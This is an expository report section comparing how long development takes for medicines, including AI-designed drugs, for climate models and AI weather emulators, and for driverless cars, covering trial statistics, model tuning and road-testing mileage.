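IQVIA reported a median time from first human trial to approval of 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Such large changes probably depend more on which drugs happened to be approved each year than on how fast companies worked.

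### Eroom's law

In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues pointed out that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

Researchers' tools improved enormously over the same period. *Managing risks in drug discovery* notes that the first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence, and that the same job later took a few days and about $1,000. Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes for the decline:

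1. The "better than the Beatles" problem. New drugs compete with good old ones, many of which are now cheap. Songwriters would have a similar problem if every Beatles song were free and people never tired of them.
2. The "cautious regulator" problem. Each scandal leads to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax. The painkiller rofecoxib looked safe in short trials, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after longer ones revealed extra heart attacks and strokes.
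3. The "throw money at it" tendency. Companies added staff and projects when profits were high, without a matching rise in new drugs.
4. The "basic research–brute force" bias. Companies used to test compounds in whole animals. They moved to screening huge numbers of compounds against a single protein, which is much faster but does not show what else a compound does in the body.

The first cause also makes trials larger. If the best existing treatment is so effective that a new drug can cut the remaining risk by only 15% instead of 30%, the formula above requires 1,591 outcomes instead of 330.

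Only the fourth cause is mainly about interactions. *Precision Medicine Through Network Language* similarly attributes drug failures partly to a reductionist approach to the body. BRAF and CETP illustrate the problem well, but many excellent medicines act on a single protein. Scannell and his colleagues did not measure how much each cause contributed.

The decline in productivity stopped around 2010. The FDA approved about 23 new drugs a year between 2001 and 2010 and about 46 a year between 2015 and 2024. Spending also rose, so productivity grew less than approvals did. In 2020 Scannell and other colleagues credited the recovery partly to better information about targets, especially from human genetics, and to a shift towards rare diseases.

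Evidence on failure rates is mixed. *The endless frontier?*, a study of more than 50,000 projects up to 2017, found that fewer were failing at each stage of human trials. But the overall success rate reported by Citeline fell from 10.4% in 2014 to 9.6%, 7.9% and then 6.7% in later editions, according to pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling*. Part of that fall may be good news, because companies now often look for signs of benefit in phase 1 and so abandon weak drugs earlier.

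### COVID-19 vaccines in eleven months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. On 8 December the UK began giving the public a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

The scientific work had begun much earlier. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported how to alter RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells, so that it does not provoke a damaging immune reaction. By 2017 researchers working on MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, had learned to hold that virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. In 2020 vaccine designers could apply both results almost immediately. Moderna, an American company with a similar vaccine, gave it to the first volunteer nine weeks after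 the sequence came out.

Companies also ran stages side by side. BioNTech and Pfizer tested several candidates in people from April, chose one in July and put it straight into a combined phase 2 and 3 trial. Factories made millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The US government committed more than $10 billion to vaccines, which removed much of the financial risk. Most drug companies avoid overlapping stages because most drugs fail, and a company would lose the money it had spent on the later stages.

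The final trial included about 43,500 people, half of whom received a placebo. It began on 27 July and had its main result by 18 November, after 170 people had caught COVID-19. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine, which makes the vaccine 95% effective. An effect this large is visible after few cases, and the cases came quickly because the virus was spreading fast. On average, participants had been observed for only about six weeks of the period when cases counted towards the result. At a tenth of the infection rate, collecting the same number of cases would have taken more than a year.

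People still had to wait three weeks between their two doses, and the FDA asked for a median of two months' safety data after the second dose.

Money and urgency alone would not have been enough to produce a COVID-19 vaccine. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for about 40 years, with large budgets, and still do not have one. HIV mutates quickly and hides inside the immune system's cells, whereas most people's immune systems can clear the COVID-19 virus without help.

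The fast COVID-19 vaccine trials could not rule out very rare harm. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 7,000. In April 2021, US regulators paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six of the nearly seven million people who had received it, all women, developed an unusual type of blood clot.

### Drugs designed with AI

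No drug discovered by AI had full FDA approval by autumn 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). Two candidates are far enough along to show where AI saves time.

#### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target for its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. Rentosertib blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico took about two and a half years to go from choosing the target to the first human trial, in early 2022.

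Its phase 2a trial, which mainly tested safety, gave 71 patients one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo. These groups were small and their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

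Insilico treated the first phase 3 patient in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres, for a year each. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, and a lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3.

| Period | Typical drug | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| First idea to first human trial | 4–6 years | About 2.5 years |
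| First human trial to start of phase 3 | About 6 years | About 4.5 years |
| Start of phase 3 to approval | About 4.5 years | 3–4 years (forecast) |

The saving in the first row plausibly comes from AI, but the others probably have more to do with the small trials. After reporting its phase 2a results in late 2024, Insilico took almost two years to begin phase 3, about as long as it had saved before the first trial.

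#### Zasocitinib

The company Nimbus used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and in 2020 it identified zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug for $4 billion at the end of 2022, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s $4B Nimbus Bet Pays Off*. The FDA is due to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve it, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

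Takeda's two main phase 3 trials of zasocitinib had 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, 2026, *Q&A*). After 16 weeks, 69% to 71% of patients taking the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11% to 13% of those on a placebo. In a separate trial against deucravacitinib, an existing pill with the same target, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 36.5% of patients and deucravacitinib in 13.9%. Stein Gold, who led that trial, attributes the difference to how selectively and how long zasocitinib acts (2026, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*).

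An approval of zasocitinib in March would come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound, which is quick. But psoriasis is common and doctors can see the effect on the skin within weeks, so the trials would have been short for any effective drug. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is also debatable. Its target was already known, and Nimbus's head of research has said he would not call it the first approved AI drug.

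#### Success rates and trial times

*IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75% of AI-enabled drugs at small companies now pass phase 1, far more than comparable drugs developed without AI. In phase 2, AI-enabled drugs succeed about as often as other drugs, and too few have finished phase 3 to compare. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense because most of these companies use AI to design molecules for known targets. A better molecule is more likely to be safe and reach its target, but it won't help patients if the target has little to do with the disease.

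If every company raised its phase 1 success rate from 47% to 75% and nothing else changed, overall success would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. The industry would need about nine programmes per approval instead of 15. That would save a lot of money, but each successful drug would spend just as long in trials.

Roland found no effect of AI on overall development speed so far. Companies use AI to find suitable patients and set up trials, yet median enrolment time rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 in 2025, partly because cancer trials, which are slow to enrol, made up a larger share. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an asthma antibody, and its two phase 3 trials need 786 people each. The first patient received the drug in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

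## Climate models

An error in a climate model can contribute to deaths decades later, because governments and engineers use climate forecasts to decide how high to build a flood wall or how much water a dam must be able to release. However, no authority certifies the models, and a failed test run injures nobody.

Climate models have many strongly interacting parts, and their forecasts take decades to check. They are a useful comparison to airliners and medicines because their developers do not have to satisfy a regulator or recruit patients. Even so, new generations of the leading models have appeared only every six to eight years.

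### How a climate model works

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of cells and calculates, in short time steps, how air, water and heat move between them. *Developments in the MPI-M Earth System Model version 1.2 (MPI-ESM1.2)*, by Mauritsen, Bader and colleagues, describes the model built by the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. One program simulates the atmosphere, another the land and its plants, a third the ocean and its ice, and a fourth the ocean's chemistry and plankton. A further program, the coupler, passes heat, water and momentum between the atmosphere and the ocean, which have different grids. *The computational and energy cost of simulation and storage for climate science*, by Acosta, Palomas and colleagues (2024), reports that this exchange took up 5–15% of the computing resources in most of the models examined, partly because programs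 that finish a step early have to wait for the others.

New features can interact in ways that their developers did not plan. The Max Planck group added a nitrogen cycle and a more detailed simulation of wildfires to its land program. The simulated fires removed nitrogen, so plants grew back thinly and regions with frequent fires became too bare. The developers changed the program so that half the nitrogen in burned plants returned to the soil. They then had to run it for several thousand more simulated years until the vegetation settled.

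Many important processes are too small for the grid. The atmosphere's cells in the standard Max Planck model are about 200 kilometres wide, so 40,000 clouds of one square kilometre each would fit into one cell. The model estimates their combined effect with an approximation, which modellers call a parameterisation. For example, it calculates the cloudy share of a cell from the relative humidity, h:

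cloudy share = 1 − √(1 − (h − c)/(1 − c)),

where c is the humidity at which clouds start to form. If c is 0.7 and h is 0.85, clouds cover 29% of the cell. Lowering c to 0.65 raises the share to 35%. Physics does not supply an exact value for c, because real clouds depend on how the humidity varies within the cell.

### Errors that cancel

The simulated Earth has to absorb as much energy from the sun as it loses to space, or it will warm or cool by itself. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre. According to *Reduction of systematic errors in climate models* (Hourdin, Rio and colleagues, 2017), a realistic surface temperature requires an accuracy of about 1 watt per square metre, but the uncertainty from clouds is much larger. Modellers therefore adjust uncertain numbers such as c until the whole model balances, which they call tuning.

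Tuning can hide faults. Suppose one program overestimates reflected sunlight by 3 watts, and the modellers unknowingly compensate by making another underestimate it by 3 watts. If someone later corrects the first program, the whole model becomes wrong by 3 watts. *Recent progress and review of issues related to Physics Dynamics Coupling* (2016) warns that a better method is likely to make a tuned model worse until someone tunes it again. Developers therefore cannot judge a new component just by putting it into the old model.

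Errors can also cancel by accident. The Max Planck group found three coding errors in its atmosphere program:

- Water froze in rising air without releasing heat, which removed 1.6 watts per square metre.
- Two parts of the program disagreed about whether cloud water was ice or liquid, which added 1.1 watts.
- The program used inconsistent values for the heat capacity of water vapour, which added 0.3 watts.

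With all three errors present, the program lost only 0.03 watts, and nobody noticed them for years. Correcting only the first would have left an error of about 1.4 watts. The problem became apparent when researchers simulated climates very different from today's and the total error grew to several watts. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air initially traps only about 4 watts, so an error of that size matters a great deal when forecasting global warming.

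### Tuning the Max Planck model

The group finished a corrected atmosphere program in October 2013 and soon discovered that the model's climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global temperature after carbon dioxide doubles, had risen from 3.5°C to about 7°C. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, explain that low clouds over the tropical oceans now disappeared quickly as the simulated Earth warmed, which let in more sunlight and caused further warming. They calculated that such a model would have warmed about 0.5°C more than the real Earth has since the nineteenth century. The developers did not want to put the errors back, so they looked for other ways to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C.

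Measuring sensitivity properly takes weeks to months, because the ocean has to settle before a 150-year run with extra carbon dioxide can begin. As a shortcut, the developers ran the atmosphere program alone for ten simulated years with observed sea temperatures, and for another ten with the sea 4°C warmer. Both runs finished overnight. The difference between them showed how much more heat the planet lost to space for each degree of warming. In the corrected program, this extra heat loss was about half what it was in the old one, which implied twice the sensitivity.

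The tuning then went through several rounds:

1. Mixing ten times as much surrounding air into small rising clouds removed most of the increase in sensitivity.
2. After other changes, the estimate rose again to nearly 5°C. A full run gave 4.8°C.
3. The developers identified the settings responsible and prepared a new version of the whole model. Its sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land, two problems that they had previously corrected with other cloud settings.
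4. They looked for a compromise, and found that changing how low, flat clouds form over cool seas also reduced the sensitivity. The final model had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C.

Interactions between parts caused this rework, with no regulator involved. The overnight test made the rework much faster, but it left out the ocean and the sea ice, so it could not reveal the problem with the ice.

The finished model reproduces past warming very well, but this is weak evidence for its forecasts because the developers tuned it to do so. Other centres differ on whether this is good practice. Mauritsen and Roeckner cite a survey of 23 centres in which 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% said they did not consider it at all. Matching the past also leaves developers with many possible settings. *Tuning the climate of a global model* (2012) presents three plausible versions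 of an earlier Max Planck model, each with different settings.

### Waiting for the ocean

The atmosphere mixes within weeks, but the deep ocean takes a thousand years or more to circulate. Modellers therefore run a new model under pre-industrial conditions until it stops drifting. Without this spin-up, they could mistake the drift for climate change.

If a model simulates 10 years a day, a 1,000-year spin-up takes 100 days. The table applies the same calculation to speeds that Acosta and colleagues collected. The last column includes time lost to queues for the computer and, at some centres, interruptions.

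| Model | Width of ocean cells | Simulated years per day | Time for 1,000 years | Time including waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM1-LR (Germany) | 1.5° | 55.6 | 18 days | 44 days |
| GFDL CM4 (US) | 0.25° | 9.98 | 100 days | 123 days |
| UKESM1 (UK) | 1° | 4.3 | 233 days | 278 days |
| HadGEM3 HH (UK) | 0.08° | 0.49 | 5.6 years | 8.1 years |

Adding processors speeds up a climate model only up to a point, because each simulated day starts from the end of the day before. The standard Max Planck model stops getting noticeably faster at 960 processors. Halving the width of the grid cells quadruples their number and usually requires time steps half as long, so the amount of computation rises about eightfold.

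Many climate models need more than 1,000 simulated years of spin-up. In *Efficient spin-up of Earth System Models using sequence acceleration*, Khatiwala (2024) writes that models usually need several thousand, which can take up to two years of real time.

A change to the ocean code can require another spin-up. About 2,500 simulated years into the spin-up of MPI-ESM1.2, the developers corrected an error in how the ocean mixes. They then had to cool the model slightly to get enough Arctic sea ice, and they changed the ocean again around year 5,400. At 45 simulated years a day, 5,400 years take about four months to compute. The group had prepared two other versions before the correction, and Mauritsen and colleagues tell users of those versions to do a new spin-up if they adopt the later code.

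Testing many combinations of settings this way is rarely practical. *Semi-automatic tuning of coupled climate models with multiple intrinsic timescales* (2022) estimates that exploring them in a full model would require 50,000 to 150,000 simulated years. At 10 simulated years a day, that would take 14 to 41 years on one computer. Centres can run different versions at the same time, but they have to pay for the computing.

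#### A faster spin-up

Khatiwala's method shortens the wait by predicting from the pattern of earlier results where a run will settle. Suppose the carbon in part of the ocean rises from 100 units to 110, then 118, then 124.4. Each rise is 80% of the one before, so the final level will be 100 + 10/(1 − 0.8) = 150. An ordinary run would need 18 steps to come within one unit of that level. A real ocean model has millions of values that settle at different speeds, so the method combines several earlier states, restarts the model from the result and repeats the process.

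The method uses mathematics from the 1960s and no AI. In tests on two models of ocean chemistry and biology, it reached equilibrium after 310 and 340 simulated years instead of 3,710 and 3,975. It was only about five times faster when the weather varied from year to year, as it does in most full-scale spin-ups. Khatiwala had already run the ocean currents for 5,000 years in the ordinary way, so these tests do not show how much time the method would save on the currents.

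### The international comparison project

Since 1995, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has asked modelling centres to run the same experiments so that researchers can compare the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, relies on these results for its reports.

| Round | Main results available | IPCC report |
|---|---|---|
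| CMIP1 and CMIP2 | Late 1990s | 2001 |
| CMIP3 | 2005–2006 | 2007 |
| CMIP5 | 2011–2013 | 2013 |
| CMIP6 | 2019–2021 | 2021 |
| CMIP7 | From 2026 | Seventh assessment |

The IPCC's timetable partly explains the gaps between generations, since centres aim to have a new model ready for each round. These deadlines can also leave them short of time. In April 2024 an email published by PAGES (2024), a network for research on past climates, described the CMIP7 schedule as tight for some or all groups. In late 2025 German centres were still preparing to freeze their code, which comes before final tuning and spin-up, according to a project report from DKRZ, the German climate computing centre.

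CMIP7 includes a smaller set of urgent experiments for the next IPCC report. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Guest post*, expected more than 30 centres to take part and the first data to appear by summer 2026. Errors in the shared input data caused some rework. CMIP IPO's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), a log kept by the project's office, records the main ones:

- In February the office announced that the ozone data for the past did not join up with the data for the period before it. It advised centres that use these data to repeat their simulations if possible. Four days later it revised the advice for the pre-industrial runs.
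- In April it replaced emissions files for two future scenarios because they contained zeros for all burning vegetation. Centres that had used those numbers had to start the runs again.
- The date for publishing results slipped from 11 May to 1 June. The system was ready by 4 June.

A simulation of 1850 to 2021 covers 172 years, so repeating one with UKESM1 would take about seven weeks. By November researchers were presenting early CMIP7 results at EERIE's seminar *All things CMIP7* (2026), though some of the data had not yet reached the public archive. CLIVAR, a research programme on the ocean and climate, will hold a workshop to analyse whatever data are available in January 2027. It gives 15 March 2027 as the deadline for research that the IPCC can use.

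### Warming from doubled carbon dioxide

Climate sensitivity is the best-known test of whether decades of model development have reduced uncertainty. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it from two groups' models, which gave about 2°C and 4°C. The committee added half a degree on each side, for a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C.

| Year | Assessment | Best estimate | Likely range |
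|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 3°C | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 2.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 3°C | 2–4.5°C |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | None | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 3°C | 2.5–4°C |

The estimated range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled was as wide in 2013 as in 1979. The IPCC's 2021 assessment halved it, mainly by combining studies of how clouds behave, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and evidence from ancient climates, rather than by using better models.

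Part of the difficulty comes from the formula for sensitivity, which is roughly F/λ. Here F is the 4 watts per square metre that doubled carbon dioxide traps, and λ is the extra heat the planet loses for each degree of warming. If λ is 1.33 watts, the sensitivity is 3°C. Lowering λ by a third of a watt raises the sensitivity to 4°C, but raising λ by the same amount lowers it only to 2.4°C. Small errors in modelling clouds therefore have large effects when λ is low, much as small changes in the rework matrix had large effects when each round created almost as much work as it finished.

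#### The hot models

Many CMIP6 models were more sensitive than their predecessors. Mark Zelinka and colleagues reported in 2020 that 10 of the first 27 had sensitivities above 4.5°C, with the highest at 5.6°C. Several of these models also simulated more warming in recent decades than thermometers had recorded.

Mauritsen and Roeckner point to a change in the way many modelling centres represented clouds outside the tropics. Some of these clouds contain both ice and liquid water. As the air warms, ice gives way to liquid, which reflects more sunlight and limits the warming. A model whose clouds start with too much ice therefore exaggerates this effect. Several groups had reduced the ice to match satellite observations, which raised their models' climate sensitivity. If the excess ice had been compensating for an error elsewhere in a model, reducing the ice could have made the model's forecasts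 less accurate.

The IPCC dealt with the problem by using other evidence to adjust its estimates of future warming instead of simply averaging the models. Engineers who take rainfall or temperature directly from one model do not benefit from that adjustment.

### Weather forecasting

Weather models solve many of the same equations as climate models, but forecasters can check a ten-day forecast after ten days. A centre that issues two forecasts a day can check 730 a year. Climatologists usually average over 30 years, so there has been time to check a climate forecast made in 1979 against one complete period and part of another.

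Daily tests have helped weather forecasting improve steadily for decades. A six-day forecast in 2015 was about as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Climate models also have a respectable record on global temperature. Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 14 were consistent with later warming after accounting for actual emissions. But those are only 17 results from almost four decades, and they cover global temperature, while the design of most flood walls depends on local rainfall or sea level.

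AI developers could use the weather record immediately. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of past weather, and in 2023 reported that it beat the leading traditional model on 90% of 1,380 measures. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European weather centre began running its own AI model alongside its traditional one in February 2025. According to *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026), AI models now outperform traditional baselines at short to medium range.

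Traditional models still contribute to this success, because researchers used one to turn scattered historical measurements into the complete maps that GraphCast trained on. Carbon Brief's *Climate modelling* page reported in April 2026 that traditional models still forecast extreme weather better than AI models. An AI model learns from past weather, and a record-breaking heatwave exceeds anything in the local record.

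### AI and warmer climates

Climate forecasting has this problem on a larger scale, since nobody has measurements from a world with twice the carbon dioxide. One approach is to train an emulator, an AI model that imitates the output of a traditional climate model. Emulators take little computing power to run, and a combined atmosphere and ocean emulator has produced realistic simulations of more than a century. But someone still has to build, tune and spin up the traditional model first, and the emulator can learn that model's errors.

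*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions* tested an ocean emulator on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, which was not in its training data. The emulator reproduced regional changes in upper-ocean temperature. But the researchers chose that period because its conditions lay within the range of the training data. They describe warming scenarios, which go beyond that range, as a remaining challenge.

*No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested how well climate emulators perform outside their training data. The researchers trained 336 models on data from particular seasons and ran 1,008 tests on other seasons. Errors grew as conditions moved further from the training data, regardless of region or model type. The researchers conclude that no current emulator has learned the underlying physics well enough to work reliably beyond its training data. That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports,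 because most emulators train on all four seasons and a summer-to-winter change differs from global warming. The consistent pattern is still a reason to distrust an emulator's forecast for a much hotter world until someone has compared it with a traditional model.

Hybrid models, such as Google's NeuralGCM, published in 2024, keep the equations for large-scale air movements and use machine learning for clouds and other small processes. NeuralGCM makes good weather forecasts and can simulate several decades of climate, but its developers reported that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

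Another hybrid replaces only the formula for cloud cover. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) describes how researchers used software to find a new equation, which is easier to inspect than a neural network, and then tuned the model automatically. Together, these changes reduced the errors in cloud cover. The new equation still needed tuning with the rest of the model, but software could do more of that work.

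Automatic tuning could shorten one of the slowest parts of model development. According to *Differentiable Programming for Earth System Modeling* (2022), modellers rely on subjective trial and error partly because most code cannot calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result. Code that could do so would let software adjust many settings at once. But the paper also warns that fitting a model too closely to observations hides errors that compensate for each other. Automatic tuning could find such combinations more easily than a person can, so developers would still need to test the model on climates not used for tuning.

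## Driverless cars

A driverless car, like an AI climate model, runs on software trained on past data and will encounter situations missing from that data. Developers can test the car on the road every day, whereas a climate forecast can take decades to check, but a failed road test can kill someone.

Google started its driverless car project in January 2009. Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020. Development took almost 12 years, much longer than most of the industry had forecast.

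### From desert races to taxis

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and none got eight miles. A year and a half later, five vehicles completed a similar course. In November 2007 six teams finished a 60-mile race through the streets of a closed air base, where their vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with each other and human drivers.

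Google hired some of the engineers from these races. By autumn 2010 its cars had driven ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. In October 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. A regular service seemed close, and several companies announced launch dates.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
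| 2012 | Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have driverless cars within five years | Waymo's public service opened eight years later, in part of Phoenix |
| 2016 | Ford planned a driverless taxi without a steering wheel for 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing the system for Ford, closed in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors planned a large taxi service for 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first gave the public driverless rides in 2022 |
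| 2018 | Waymo planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, by the early 2020s | In November 2026 it had about 4,500 vehicles and gave just over 70,000 rides a day |
| 2019 | Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla's first service began in 2025, with an employee in each car |

Waymo expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated this growth to a million rides a week by early 2026. The actual figure in November 2026 was a little over half a million, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

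Regulation and a lack of money do not explain most of the 12 years. Arizona let companies run driverless cars without first proving their safety to a state regulator. Waymo began carrying members of the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017, with trained drivers at the wheel, but took more than three years to open a driverless service to everyone there. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could afford to spend billions on the project.

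#### Cruise

Cruise was Waymo's main American rival until a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it usually would after such a crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet.

Pulling over is normally sensible, because driverless cars that stopped where they were had blocked streets in San Francisco, sometimes for hours. Mary Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety agency, describes these blockages in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. The manoeuvre worked as designed, but its interaction with the program that classified the collision made it dangerous. Similarly, the 737 MAX crashes happened because software that was working correctly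 received false sensor readings.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars and had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors ended the taxi project in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money needed to expand it. Cruise could probably have fixed the software fault, but it had also lost the regulator's trust.

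#### Tesla and the Chinese companies

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that can steer, brake and change lanes, but its customers must watch the road and be ready to take over. The company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one.

The Chinese company Baidu started a fully driverless service in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. By October 2025 it was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had given that spring. Its competitor Pony.ai had more than 1,000 vehicles at the end of 2025 and planned to have 3,000 a year later. WeRide, another Chinese company, runs driverless taxis in Abu Dhabi.

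It is hard to say how safe most of these services are. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies in the US data do not publish their driverless mileage.

### Why a demonstration is easier than a service

The research organisation RAND points out that a road test can show that a car has basic driving skills but not how safe it is. One reason is that dangerous situations are rare and varied. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of situation that a car cannot handle, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. The car will meet one about every 10,000 miles, so it has a 99% chance of completing a 100-mile demonstration without trouble and a 90% chance of completing all ten of Google's 100-mile routes.

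A large taxi service would meet such situations often. Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week in spring 2026, based on totals from Quartz (2026) and the company for the end of March and the end of June. At that rate, it would meet 400 of them a week. Correcting the software for one kind would prevent only a thousandth of these encounters, and the cars would have to drive 10 million miles, on average, to find any particular kind.

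Cummings describes a crash in March 2023 in which a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. The car's software had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The laser sensor had measured the position correctly, but the software rejected the measurement.

Other road users also react to the car. In 2009 one of Google's cars got stuck at a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept edging forward. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, wrongly predicted that an oncoming Toyota Prius would turn, and braked in the middle of the junction. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured. Recordings of past traffic are of limited use for finding these faults because they show how people responded to some other car's behaviour.

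Third, a correction can cause new faults or bring back old ones. If a car hits a piece of debris, its engineers might make it brake sooner for objects it cannot identify. The car may then brake for shadows, and drivers behind may run into it. Reducing the braking could bring back the first problem. Retraining a neural network adjusts a huge number of internal values at once, so engineers cannot confine the change to one module. They have to test the whole system again, including in situations it used to handle well.

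### How many miles would prove that deaths are rare?

Suppose that each mile carries a probability p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p need this chance to be at most 5%, so

n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 1.09/100,000,000, the formula gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

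Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for two harder tests and for less serious outcomes:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, so the rate is no higher than for humans | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
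| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first test needs the fewest miles, but a good car could easily fail it. A car twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths over 275 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of passing by having none. Even a car ten times as safe as human drivers would have about a one in four chance of failing.

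The last test takes longer because random variation can hide a modest improvement. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths, and cars 20% safer in about 99. A count of that size typically varies by about ten either way by chance, so a gap of 25 is just large enough to detect with the 80% probability assumed in the last row. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months and 11 billion in more than 50 years.

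#### Aviation's target

The limit for an airliner is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Proving by testing alone that an airliner meets this limit would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand.

Butler and Finelli reached an even larger figure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see a failure, which is more than a million years with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

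Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could test a program, correct each fault and predict its final reliability from how quickly it improved. They applied this method to six experimental programs. One failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. But the last of the 23 faults would cause a failure so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Finding the equivalent fault in each of the other programs would take tens of thousands of years or more.

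Besides testing and analysing failures, aircraft makers add backups so that a system fails only if several things go wrong at once. That works well for parts that wear out independently, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume two separately written programs will fail independently, because the programmers may make the same mistake.

#### After a software change

*Certified Control* (2021), a paper on car safety, argues that any change to a driverless car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles driven with the earlier version. If Waymo replaced its software once a month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at Waymo's present rate of driving. Human drivers would be involved in about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so a month without deaths would reveal very little about the new version's safety.

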